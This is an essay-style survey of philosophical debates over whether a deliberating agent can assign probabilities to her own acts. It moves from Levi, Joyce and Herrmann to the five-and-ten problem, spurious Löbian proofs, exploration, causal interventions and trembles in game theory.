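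### Levi's price of 0 or 1

Levi assumes that an agent has a probability for a proposition A only if she has a definite fair price for bets on A. In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), James Joyce reconstructs Levi's argument with a contract in which the agent names a number p between 0 and 1. She receives 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if A is true and 1 − p² dollars if A is false.

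If A is something like rain, she does best on average by naming her actual probability. Suppose it is 0.7. Naming 0.7 gets her 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it doesn't, an average of 79 cents. Naming 1 gets her a dollar or nothing, an average of 70 cents.

If A is her own act, she can get the full dollar by naming 1 and doing A, or by naming 0 and not doing it. Any number in between loses her money. So she will name 1 if she prefers to do A and 0 if she prefers not to. Levi concludes that if a rational agent had a probability for her own act, it could only be 0 or 1. He thinks this would make principles of rational choice vacuous.

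### What the bets measure

Rabinowicz replies that offering 16 for 4 raises the probability the offer is supposed to measure. Herrmann reports that Hájek makes the same objection in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and rejects identifying probabilities with betting rates. The same moral hazard causes trouble for bets on one's own acts in Savage's theory.

Spohn cannot easily reject this reply, because earlier in the same paper he argues that probabilities and utilities can be meaningful even if nobody can define them in terms of observable behaviour. He does expect them to affect behaviour in some observable way, but this need not include a betting rate for every proposition.

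Joyce replies that once the agent has settled on A, she is certain that she will do it, so she should price the bet at 1. But this price doesn't show what she believed while she was still deliberating, when her probability for A could have been anything and could have changed several times.

Rabinowicz and Hájek also object that Spohn's argument rules out too much. Philosophers who share his view generally allow an agent to forecast her future choices. But a large enough bet on a future act would also give her a reason to perform it, so by the same argument she could not assign a probability to that act either.

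This objection depends on the size of the bet, and Spohn was writing about small stakes. Suppose Hyperion will decide next week, after hearing a prophecy, whether to fight. He thinks there is a 30% chance that he will then want to fight, and he expects to feel strongly either way. He should pay up to 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if he fights, because a dollar will not change his mind. Small bets can measure his forecast of next week's choice. If he already knows what he prefers, the same bet is worth either a dollar or nothing to him. That value also matches his probability of fighting, if Joyce is right that someone who has made up his mind is certain of what he will do.

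### Do act probabilities do any work?

In Savage's theory, Spohn is plainly right that an agent's probabilities for her own acts play no role in her decision. Jeffrey's formula U(A) = v(A)/P(A) contains the probability of the act, but Herrmann calls its role "fairly underwhelming". If Hyperion's probability for fighting rises from 0.1 to 0.2, v(fight) changes from −9,400 to −18,800, and the desirability of fighting stays at −94,000.

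Rabinowicz points out that even if act probabilities had no use, that would be no reason to forbid them. He also suggests a modest use for them, which is to let an agent spend less time thinking about options she is unlikely to take.

They matter more when a choice is evidence about something else. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes how this works in Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box, or that box together with a transparent one that contains $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Suppose your probability for the million is 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. If you think you are equally likely to do either, your overall probability for the million is 0.5. If you become 80% confident that you will take one box, it rises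 to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Your forecast of your choice therefore affects what you expect to find, and so affects the expected utility of your options. This may lead you to revise the forecast.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory weights the outcomes by the agent's overall probability that the million is there. Her act probabilities do not appear in the formula, but they help determine this number. They do not affect the ranking, because taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more by the causal formula. But Spohn counts an event as dependent on an act whenever its probability differs according to whether the agent performs the act. The million depends on her choice in this sense, so under his principle she could have no overall probability for it and could not apply the causal formula.

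Joyce thinks we need act probabilities to explain what it is for an agent to regard something as her choice. He proposes a condition called *Efficacy*:

P(A \ dA) = 1.

Here dA is the proposition that her deliberation will end in a decision to do A, and the backslash indicates a *causal* conditional probability, which measures how likely her decision would make A. An ordinary conditional probability would be unsuitable because it also reflects what her decision is merely evidence for. If someone's joints ache before it rains, and the ache usually makes her decide to stay indoors, then her decision is good evidence of rain, even though she does not think it causes the rain.

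An agent can use efficacy to distinguish her options from everything else in her model. Joyce argues that she cannot have the beliefs efficacy requires without also having unconditional probabilities for an act A and for not-A, so she must assign probabilities to her acts. He also uses her probabilities for her decisions to explain causally why she acts, although they do not make the act rational. He agrees with Spohn and Levi that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning.

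### Gaps in belief

Hájek argues that if deliberation removed an agent's probabilities for her options, much of Bayesian theory would be threatened, including the usual account of how she should revise her beliefs. A probability she had yesterday would vanish when she started to deliberate and reappear when she finished, though she would have learned nothing that accounted for either change. Other events would lose their probabilities too. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to go on holiday to Italy or to Iraq, and his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he has none for his wife being worried. Spohn accepted this consequence for events that depend on acts.

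In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think such gaps are ordinary and harmless. They imagine that Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, but she has not yet arrived at another number. They say deliberation is also a way of updating one's beliefs, in this case about what one will do.

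This defence applies only to agents who need time to think. Liu and Price acknowledge that a fast enough thinker could in principle eliminate such gaps. Herrmann's agents are ideal reasoners, so the example gives little reason to leave gaps in their beliefs.

Liu and Price base another argument on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on *transparency*. If somebody asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you try to remember, but if they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you think about the weather instead of examining your mind. Similarly, you normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by considering what there is most reason to do. Liu and Price conclude that while you are deciding, you can have a probability for your act that expresses how far your deliberation has progressed, but not one that rests on evidence about yourself, as an observer's would.

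This claim is weaker than Spohn's because it restricts what an act probability can be based on but still allows a model to contain one. Liu and Price also accept that an agent has act probabilities in some looser senses. For example, she might remember the probability she assigned before she began deliberating, or carry a phone that predicts her behaviour.

In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Liu and Price start from Ramsey's theory, in which a degree of belief is a disposition to accept or reject gambles. They compare the gambles to a bank of switches that the agent can set as she pleases. The settings reveal her beliefs about everything else, but nothing reveals a belief about the settings themselves. A bet on how she will set a switch only adds a reward for setting it one way.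 Joyce's theory counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, while Ramsey's keeps intentions separate from beliefs. Joyce also holds that, while deliberating, an agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, which Liu and Price regard as central to Levi's position.

They are right that some of the dispute is verbal, but not all of it is. One could call Hyperion's leaning towards flight either a belief or an intention. But he does not intend to end up in Tartarus, and choosing a word for his leaning does not settle whether he can assign a probability to ending up there.

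### Desirability tracking

Herrmann takes an intermediate position, using a condition he calls *desirability tracking*. Roughly, an agent regards something as under her control if learning that it would be better makes it more likely to happen. The weather does not meet this condition, because learning that rain would save her garden does not make rain more probable.

Let L(E) be the event that the agent learns E and nothing else before she has to act. L(E) differs from E because E can be true without her learning it. A *partition* is a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true, such as "Hyperion fights" and "Hyperion flees". U(A | E) is the desirability of A and E together.

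A partition is *strongly desirability tracking* if, for each of its members Aₙ, the agent might learn some Eₙ such that

1. U(Aₙ | Eₙ) > U(Aₘ | Eₙ) for every other member Aₘ, and
2. P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) = 1.

In addition, anything she might learn that satisfies condition 1 for some member must also satisfy condition 2 for that member. In other words, each option could turn out to be best, and she is certain to take whichever one does.

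In Herrmann's example, Hyperion wants to fight Apollo if Apollo comes alone, but not if Apollo's sister Artemis helps him. Before deciding, Hyperion asks the prophetess Phoebe whether Artemis will come. Phoebe is never wrong, but she may not answer. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Probability | What Hyperion does | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis helps, and Phoebe tells him | 0.2 | Flees | 0 |
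| Artemis helps, and Phoebe is silent | 0.2 | Fights | −10 |
| Apollo is alone, and Phoebe tells him | 0.3 | Fights | 10 |
| Apollo is alone, and Phoebe is silent | 0.3 | Fights | 10 |

For fleeing, let E be "Artemis helps". Given E, fleeing has desirability 0 and fighting has desirability −10. If Hyperion learns E, he is certain to flee, so both conditions hold.

For fighting, Herrmann takes E to be T, the proposition that is certain to be true, so learning only T means learning nothing. The more obvious choice, "Apollo is alone", does not work because Hyperion never flees when Apollo is alone. "Hyperion flees and Apollo is alone" is therefore the impossible proposition and has no desirability to compare. Given T, the desirability of fighting is (0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 5, and that of fleeing is 0. Fighting is Hyperion's default, and he is certain to fight if Phoebe is silent.

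The partition therefore passes the test, and until he hears from Phoebe, Hyperion assigns a probability of 0.8 to fighting. This number reflects his uncertainty about what he will learn. For Herrmann, what an agent learns can also come from calculations she has not yet finished in her head.

Sometimes an agent can only try. A partition is *weakly desirability tracking* if, for each Aₙ, there is some Eₙ that satisfies condition 1 above, together with

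2. P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) > P(Aₙ | Eₙ), and
3. P(Aₘ | L(Eₙ)) ≤ P(Aₘ | Eₙ) for every other member Aₘ.

Again, if something she might learn satisfies condition 1 for some member, it must also satisfy condition 2. Suppose that when Hyperion learns that Artemis is coming, he tries to flee, but one time in four he loses his temper and fights instead. His probability for fleeing is 0.75 given that he learns she is coming, but only 0.375 given just that she is coming, which leaves open whether he learns it. Condition 2 compares these two numbers to separate the effect of his learning that she is coming from the effect of her coming.

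Condition 3 matters only if there are at least three options. Without this condition, learning E could make the best option slightly more likely while moving a lot of probability from a tolerable option to a terrible one.

Herrmann applies the weak condition to an example that Katia Vavova takes from Berislav Marušić. A runner is deciding whether to run a marathon, but has evidence that she may give up even if she decides to run. She can still deliberate despite this evidence, which means only that she has partial control.

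Herrmann leaves open whether tracking is sufficient for control or only necessary. It does not seem sufficient. Suppose a passenger and her driver hear the same traffic reports and want the same things. Whenever she learns that the coast road would be better, she becomes certain that they will take it. The choice of road passes even the strong test, although she has no influence on it. Herrmann mentions that one could replace the conditional probabilities with causal ones, as in Efficacy. The choice of road would then fail the test, because her hearing the report does not cause the driver to turn.

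The strict inequality in condition 1 has another odd result. A shopper who is indifferent between two identical tins does not control which one she takes, because neither could turn out to be better. Herrmann accepts this and would treat "she takes one of the tins" as the option.

He agrees with Levi that once an agent has learned everything she is going to learn, she is certain what she will do, so she never has several acts open to her at once. But he also agrees with Joyce and Hájek that she can assign probabilities to her acts until then, and he uses these probabilities to identify which propositions count as acts. He thinks that Spohn and Levi violate richness by leaving the acts out, and that Joyce and Hájek violate austerity by allowing her to do what she is certain she will not do.

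### This morning's toast and tomorrow's

Spohn considers the objection that people often give probabilities to their own acts. He might say that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He interprets this as a forecast of the situations he will face. For example, it is unlikely that the temperature will be above 20 degrees or that somebody will offer him 1,000 marks to wear shorts. He thinks the remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to put them on.

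This interpretation does not remove the act probability. If Spohn is certain that he will wear shorts exactly when that is best, then "I will wear shorts" has the same probability as "wearing shorts will be best". A model that contains the second probability implicitly contains the first.

Ramsey also distinguished present from future choices. He thought that someone can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a question of fact, but only by treating her future self as if it were somebody else. Liu and Price illustrate the difference with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning, the owner asks whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer the question about today only by deciding, but he answers the one about tomorrow with a forecast, and for a week his forecasts are wrong. The exasperated owner then asks whether he will have toast today and whether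 he expects to order it today. On Moran's view, the second question only repeats the first.

For Herrmann, an agent's uncertainty about her choice depends on whether she might still learn something that would change her mind, not on the date of the choice in itself. A guest who cannot stand toast can be certain today about next year's breakfasts, and one still thinking about the menu can be uncertain about today's. Hájek ends his paper by saying that he is highly confident, but not certain, that he will reward himself with a glass of red wine. Herrmann classes this as a forecast of a future decision, so it does not count against Levi's claim about the moment of choice.

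The guest's week of wrong forecasts is evidence about what he will order today as well as tomorrow, but the two views still differ on how he can use it. Liu and Price think he cannot base a probability on it while he is deciding about today's toast. Herrmann's agent takes all her evidence into account, including evidence about herself, so in the guest's place she would use it for both mornings.

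## When an agent is certain she will not do something

Suppose Hyperion has heard everything he is going to hear before he acts, and is now certain that he will flee. Earlier, he gave fighting a probability of 0.1, so its desirability was

U(fight) = v(fight) / P(fight) = −9,400 / 0.1 = −94,000.

As he becomes more certain that he will flee, v and P shrink in proportion, so v/P stays the same until P reaches zero, when it becomes 0/0. The definition then requires only that 0 = 0 × U, which is true for every number U, so his model does not determine how bad a fight would be.

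Austerity gets rid of the fraction by deleting the act. "Hyperion fights" becomes F, which has no desirability and no place in the ranking. This also removes the comparison between fighting and fleeing that Hyperion was making a moment ago. Yet if someone asks why he is running away, he will probably answer that a fight would have gone badly.

One could set the missing value to −94,000, which the fraction equals at every positive probability of a fight. This works only if the worlds in which he fights keep the same relative probabilities as their total probability shrinks to zero. If the only fights still possible near the end are ones in which he goes mad or Apollo secretly loses his strength, the fraction approaches some other number.

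### Levi's vacuity argument

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent who forecasts her own choice gets into this position whenever she has to choose. He calls an option *feasible* if it is available to her, and *admissible* if her beliefs and values permit her to choose it. For someone who maximises expected utility, the admissible options are the best of the feasible ones. Suppose she has probabilities for her own acts. Then:

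1. She is certain that she will choose an admissible option.
2. She knows which options are admissible.
3. So she is certain that she will not choose any of the others, and gives each of them probability zero.
4. An act that she is certain she will not perform is not feasible for her.
5. So all her feasible options are admissible, and the rule "choose an admissible option" excludes nothing.

Levi thinks people need rules of choice to criticise their own decisions, and that the rules allow this only if they sometimes exclude an option. He therefore gives up the assumption that an agent has probabilities for her own acts. He grants that one could instead accept step 5 without contradiction.

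Others found the same difficulty but did not draw the same conclusion from it. Herrmann quotes Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1979 that "foresight undoes choosing", and Brian Skyrms, who thought a theory of decision has to strike a careful balance between too much self-knowledge and too little.

### Is she certain that she will choose well?

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects the vacuity argument. He objects to step 1 on the grounds that a rational agent need not be certain that she is rational. This is true, but it would be odd if people could make choices only because they doubted their own rationality. Schick also showed that the argument doesn't need to assume the agent is rational. If Hyperion knows that he always does the first thing that comes into his head, and knows that the first thing was to run, then fighting has probability zero for him too.

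Levi derives step 1 from his argument about bets. He reasons that if Hyperion prefers fleeing, Hyperion should be willing to pay a full dollar for a bet that pays a dollar if he flees, so he must be certain that he will flee.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that Hyperion is willing only to flee *and* take the bet. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he is unsure whether he will change lanes. Levi answers that in his example the combination is one of the options, so Hyperion cannot doubt that one half will follow the other. But this only makes Hyperion certain of what he will do if he chooses the combination. It does not settle how certain he was, before choosing, of what he would do.

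Step 2 is doubtful during most of an agent's deliberation. Until the prophetess Phoebe has spoken or stayed silent, Hyperion does not know whether fighting is admissible. Hájek makes this point and Herrmann agrees, but Levi is concerned with what he calls the "Moment of Truth", when the agent knows enough about her values, beliefs and options to apply her rule. At that moment steps 1 to 3 look right for an ideal reasoner. Jeffrey accepted this, writing that an act has probability 1 if it is fully in your power and you prefer it to every alternative. If two options tie for best, the agent is still certain that she won't take a worse one.

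Levi distinguishes certainty from probability zero, but Step 3 does not. If a fair coin is tossed endlessly, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but he thinks there is still a serious possibility that it will not. An act could likewise have probability zero and still be a serious possibility, which is all Levi requires of an option.

He therefore needs absolute certainty, which he infers from the fact that the agent is willing to pay the full price for the bet. But if she maximizes expected value, she would also be willing to pay the full price for a bet on the coin. The prices differ only if she refuses bets that she could lose and could not win, as strict coherence requires. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory has no gap between probability one and certainty, because only F has probability zero. Levi's argument is therefore harder for an austere agent to resist than for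 most others.

### Can she do what she is certain she will not do?

Joyce rejects step 4. In the passages Herrmann quotes, he calls a proposition a serious *epistemic* possibility if it is consistent with everything the agent is certain of, and a serious *practical* possibility if she has to take it into account in deciding. Levi thinks a proposition can be practically possible only if it is epistemically possible. Joyce thinks whether this holds depends on why the agent is certain.

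Suppose Hyperion's palace has two gates. If he is certain that he will not leave by the north gate because someone has bricked it up, he can stop considering it. But suppose he is certain only because he has decided on the south gate. He could change his mind, which would destroy his evidence that he will not use the north gate and create evidence that he will. Joyce concludes that this sort of evidence cannot remove an act from consideration, because the agent controls the evidence. Hájek gives the simpler example of a diner who is certain that he will order red wine but can still order white.

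Herrmann argues that both of them break austerity. If Hyperion thought there was any chance he would change his mind, he should not have been certain about the gate. So he also gives zero probability to changing his mind, and Joyce credits him with the power to do something he does in none of his worlds. Nothing Hyperion expects to happen depends on whether he has this power. Herrmann also sees no reason why an agent who regards herself as part of nature should treat a certainty about her own decision differently from a certainty about bricks. He thinks Joyce comes dangerously close to a libertarian view of free will, on which people could have acted otherwise even if everything before the act had been the same.

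The charge is correct if one accepts austerity, but it applies to much more than free will. Austerity also excludes Hyperion's plan to bring the roof down if Apollo attacks, once Hyperion is certain that Apollo will not. That plan is not mysterious, and Hyperion's belief that the north gate would open if he pushed it could be just as ordinary.

Herrmann accepts step 5 instead, so Hyperion never has several acts open to him at once. Levi would call him a "rational automaton" rather than a rational agent, because he can predict his own choices but cannot use a rule to evaluate them. Herrmann says naturalism may require accepting this. That is a smaller concession than it sounds, because the rule still affects which acts Hyperion rules out beforehand. If Phoebe tells him that Artemis is coming, his probability for fighting falls to zero because fleeing is now better.

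An automaton also has to make sense of regret. Herrmann imagines someone who chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and then faces a series of similar choices. When she says "I should have gone into the other room", he interprets her as drawing a lesson about later rooms. This interpretation works less well for a decision that nobody will face again.

### The five-and-ten problem

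The dispute over which acts count as options is about more than terminology, because excluding an act can lead to a bad choice. A puzzle from research on embedded agency shows how. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money she gets. Demski and Garrabrant explain how she could end up with the $5 because she knows too much about herself.

Suppose she is certain that she will take the $5. Then "either I don't take the $10, or I get nothing" is true in every world she considers possible. If she treats this as the forecast "if I take the $10, I get nothing", she has a reason to take the $5, as she was already certain she would. Since she never takes the $10, she never discovers her mistake.

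Demski and Garrabrant make this precise with two short programs. The environment, U, returns 10 if the agent outputs 10 and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The agent, A, has access to both programs' code. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, U returns x, and if A outputs 10, U returns y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. If it runs out of time, it outputs 10.

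It may not run out of time, though one would expect it to. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, U pays 5, and if A outputs 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable, and that A searches for long enough to find the proof.
2. Then A outputs 5, because 5 is greater than 0, and U pays 5. So the first half of P is true.
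3. A does not output 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The system in which A looks for proofs can reproduce this reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
6. A finds the proof and outputs 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Each step is valid, and P is a true sentence about the two programs. The mistake is using the second half of P to predict the payoff from taking the $10. A longer search doesn't help, since the program takes the $10 only if it stops searching before it finds the proof.

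The example is slightly unfair, because the program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that starts with the shortest proofs, accepts any proof about what both acts pay, and then takes the better one. It gets the $10 here, because the real payoffs are easy to prove. But if someone makes the environment harder to analyse without changing how it behaves, the spurious proof can be the shortest. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary could also supply a spurious proof to make an agent of this kind take any action.

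People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This is an absurd account of what taking the $5 would involve, but harmless because she still takes the $10.

An austere model would not contain the false forecast. In it, "she doesn't take the $10, or she gets nothing" and "she doesn't take the $10, or she gets $10" are the same proposition, because both are certain to be true. But nothing in the model would count against taking the $5 either.

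Herrmann can say that his agent would never have become certain of taking the $5, because while she gave both acts a positive probability, she expected $10 from one and $5 from the other. This is a good answer if her certainty comes from deliberation, but Demski and Garrabrant are worried about an agent who becomes certain by studying her own program. The usual theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and the output of a known program is a logical truth. Herrmann's models can include worlds in which a program outputs something it cannot output, as long as the agent has not worked out that this is impossible. Demski and Garrabrant agree that real agents are not logically omniscient, but think such agents could still come to know their own actions in advance.

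### Staying uncertain until the end

The remedy that adds least to the theory is for the agent not to become certain too early. Suppose she starts by assigning a probability of one half to taking each bill, and halves the probability of the worse act in every round of thought. After ten rounds, the probability that she takes the $5 is about 0.0005, and the desirability of taking it is still 5. She can compare the two acts for as long as she is deliberating, because neither act's probability reaches zero.

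Skyrms developed theories in which an agent takes into account her provisional forecast of her own choice. Huttegger reports that Joyce follows Skyrms and thinks a fully rational decision has to use all the information that deliberation can provide. Jeffrey similarly held that an agent acts on the probabilities and desirabilities she has at the end of deliberation, not those she started with. But if an ideal agent is sure she can carry out her choice, her final probabilities give every worse act zero. So although she can act on her final opinions, she has to compare her options using earlier ones.

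The agent also needs something to be uncertain about. Skyrms described his deliberators as only "qualitatively Bayesian" because they follow a simple rule for making up their minds instead of doing a full calculation. A perfect reasoner could work out where the rule would lead her and adopt that result immediately. Hyperion can wait for Phoebe, but the agent in the five-and-ten problem can wait only for her own reasoning. This remedy also cannot help her if she is already certain at the start that she will take the $5.

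### Random exploration

The desirability of every act is well defined if the agent is never completely certain of what she will do. One could argue that no real agent should ever be completely certain, since her hardware might fail, for instance. But the desirabilities defined this way can be badly wrong.

Suppose that an agent normally takes the $5, and takes the $10 in only ten cases out of a million. In nine of these, a cosmic ray has damaged her circuits, and the whole outcome is worth −100. In the tenth she is working properly and gets $10. Then

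U(take the $10) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89,

so she takes the $5. Her beliefs are accurate, because anyone who saw her take the $10 should expect her to be damaged. But taking the $10 doesn't cause the damage. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example about an agent that always turns left because only a damaged agent would turn right. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that if such an agent supposes that it takes the better act, it should also suppose that it needs repair, and be willing to pay a significant sum for a reset.

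*Epsilon-exploration* adds a better source of uncertainty. The agent takes each act at random with some small probability, so that she can learn what usually follows when she is working properly. If exploration leads her to take the $10 in one case out of a thousand, damage accounts for only about 0.9% of the cases in which she takes it, and its desirability rises to about 9. If m is the share of those cases that involve damage, the desirability is 10 − 110m. This is above 5 only if m is below 1/22, so she has to take the $10 undamaged more than 21 times as often as she takes it damaged.

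Demski and Garrabrant add the condition that she must not be able to predict when she is about to explore. Otherwise, she could treat what happens when she explores as irrelevant to her ordinary choices.

Even with perfect exploration, she learns only what happens when she takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. Stealing as a rare random act might benefit the agent, since the interviewer cannot foresee it and may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. But if the agent concluded from this that stealing was a good policy, the interviewer would foresee the thefts and not hire it.

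*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives an example in which the error makes a bad act look good. Suppose you get a reward if you close your eyes unintentionally and a punishment if you close them on purpose. You sensibly decide to keep them open, so if they close, it will most likely be an accident. "I close my eyes" then has a high expected utility, although you would regret choosing it.

One could describe the options more narrowly, as "I close my eyes on purpose" or "she takes the $10 while undamaged". The second option has the correct value, $10, in the cosmic-ray example. But if the agent is certain that only damage could make her take the $10, this narrower act has probability zero, and its desirability is 0/0 again. Schwarz instead proposes that models should include special propositions for the agent to choose among. These propositions do not describe any act or anything else in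 the world, so an austere theorist would ask why a picture of the world should include them.

Exploration satisfies austerity because the agent really might take either bill, but it requires changing the agent. Someone who is certain she will never drink poison would have to start drinking it occasionally to have a well-defined opinion about it.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

A logic-based agent can use a stricter rule, under which she looks for a proof that she will not perform some act and performs the act if she finds one. *Achilles Heels* reports that an agent must be willing to defy such proofs in order to avoid spurious ones.

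Suppose the agent's proof system proves only truths. Then it cannot prove that she will not take the $10, since she would respond to the proof by taking it, making the proved statement false. She therefore never has to carry out the threat. She can also never rule out either act by proof, so every option remains a serious possibility for her, as Levi wanted.

The rule's main drawback is a loss of richness. An observer could work out from her program what she will do, but she has made herself unable to prove it. The rule is also only as safe as the proof system. If a mistake in the system lets her prove that she will not set fire to her house, she will set fire to it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a version for probabilities, in which an agent who is too sure of what she will do does something else. This is a good way to keep exploration unpredictable, but it makes any very confident forecast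 of her own choice false.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's theorem depends on three assumptions about an agent who can form sentences that refer to themselves: if she believes P and believes that P implies Q, she believes Q; if she believes P, she believes that she believes it; and she believes everything her logic can prove. Standard logics of knowledge contain all three, along with the principle "if I know P, then P is true". Löb's theorem then lets her prove every P, including contradictions. The paper offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid this result. Any such repair has to restrict one of the three assumptions or the self-referential sentences, so it is likely to limit how freely she can reason about her own reasoning.

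### Supposing what she has ruled out

The remaining remedies let the agent evaluate the act while she stays certain that she will not do it. One is to treat conditional probabilities as primitive. Popper's axioms allow P(she gets $10 | she takes the $10) to equal 1 even if P(she takes the $10) = 0. Rabinowicz mentions a similar possibility, in which an agent has probabilities conditional on an act even if the act itself has probability zero or no probability at all.

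This breaks austerity, because she now has detailed opinions about an act that she is certain she won't perform. It doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem either. When B is that act, the axiom P(A | B) · P(B) = P(A and B) becomes x · 0 = 0, which any x satisfies, so she could equally well be certain that she would get nothing by performing it. The axioms allow the right conditional probability but don't require it, and she will never observe anything that corrects a wrong one.

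Causal decision theory can do better because it specifies how to calculate the number. In Judea Pearl's method, which Soares and Fallenstein describe, a graph represents what causes what. To evaluate an act, the agent removes every arrow leading into the act, sets the act to the chosen value, and works out the effects. In the cosmic-ray example, this removes the connection between the damage and the choice, so the damage stays as improbable as before.

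| How the agent evaluates taking the $10 | Probability of damage used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on taking it | 0.9 | −89 |
| Conditional on taking it, with exploration once in a thousand cases | about 0.009 | about 9 |
| Intervening to take it | 0.000009 | about 10 |

The method gives the same answer even if she is certain that she will take the $5. But then she is considering a break in the course of nature that she is certain will not happen, which a strictly austere model cannot include. Herrmann allows some versions of causal decision theory if the act has a positive probability.

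Giving each act a positive probability is not always enough. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two identical deterministic programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. An intervention changes one program's act without changing p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Even if each program regards both of its own acts as possible, this calculation gives weight to cases in which the programs act differently, which both are certain cannot happen.

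Soares and Fallenstein have a more basic worry about where the graph comes from. It must represent the agent's act as a single point that one can cut off from its causes. Described accurately, a computer's act results from a great many transistors switching. The model might leave these out, but some choices require more computation than others and could make the machine overheat, so the omitted details may affect which act is best. An agent who models herself in detail will find it harder to say where to cut.

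### Trembles and unexpected moves

Players in a game have to form beliefs about moves they do not expect anyone to make. Game theorists often assume *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that every player is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This includes each player's knowledge that she will play rationally, which leads to Levi's argument. Rabinowicz thinks a weaker assumption, taken from Schick, is enough for most purposes. Under this assumption, each player believes that the *others* are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on, but she need not take any view of her own rationality.

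This deals with her own excluded acts but not the other players'. Suppose Hyperion can guard his palace gate, at no loss to himself, or leave it unguarded. Apollo can stay at home or attack, and he wants to attack only if the gate is unguarded.

| | Apollo stays at home | Apollo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the gate | Hyperion 1, Apollo 1 | Hyperion 1, Apollo 0 |
| Leave it unguarded | Hyperion 1, Apollo 0 | Hyperion 0, Apollo 1 |

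Guarding the gate is never worse for Hyperion than leaving it unguarded, and it is better if Apollo attacks. Leaving it unguarded is therefore *weakly dominated*, and a cautious player avoids weakly dominated strategies. If Apollo is certain that Hyperion is cautious, he stays at home. But if Hyperion is certain that Apollo will stay at home, he can rule out an attack, and guarding the gate no longer has any advantage. Hyperion might then leave it unguarded, so Apollo cannot rule this out and might attack. That gives Hyperion a reason to guard the gate, and the reasoning starts again.

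Larry Samuelson showed in 1992 that this circularity cannot be resolved in some games if it is assumed to be common knowledge that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy. In the example, suppose that each player counts as possible exactly those strategies that a cautious opponent might choose. If an attack is possible, Hyperion must guard the gate, so Apollo must stay at home and an attack is impossible. If an attack is impossible, Hyperion may guard the gate or not, so Apollo may attack or stay at home, and an attack is possible. The conflict arises because a cautious player excludes nothing the opponent could do, while a player who is confident that the opponent is rational excludes irrational play.

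Reinhard Selten had suggested in 1975 that theorists treat every player as liable to make mistakes. In his theory, a player's hand may "tremble", so every strategy has at least a small probability, and the theorist looks at what happens as these probabilities approach zero. If Apollo attacks by mistake with probability ε, guarding the gate is worth 1 to Hyperion and leaving it unguarded is worth 1 − ε. Hyperion therefore guards it however small ε is, and Apollo's best choice is to stay at home.

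Trembles are the game theorist's version of exploration, and they raise the same question of what to infer from an unlikely act. Selten assumed that mistakes are independent, so if Apollo approaches a guarded gate, Hyperion should treat this as a slip and expect him to behave sensibly from then on. But Hyperion could instead conclude that Apollo has gone mad, or knows another way in. Hyperion's best response depends on which explanation is the least improbable, and letting ε shrink to zero does not determine which one that is.

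With lexicographic beliefs, players do not need to make mistakes. Hyperion's first probability function can give an attack probability zero, while his second gives it a positive probability, which breaks the tie in favour of guarding the gate. Apollo can be certain, in his own first function, that there is a guard. Each player is then cautious while still confident that the other is rational, but only because Hyperion's model includes the attack even though his first function gives it probability zero. If austerity removes the attack from his model, he has no reason to guard the gate, and Apollo has no reason to be sure that he will.

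## Forecasts that change what they forecast

If Hyperion rules out an attack on his gate, he may leave it unguarded, and the unguarded gate would tempt Apollo to attack. His forecast that there will be no attack then helps to cause one. Forecasts that affect what they forecast are common. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail, and investors who are sure that a technology will never work may withhold the money that would have made it work. Austerity requires an agent to exclude whatever she is certain will not happen, but in these cases her certainty affects whether it happens.

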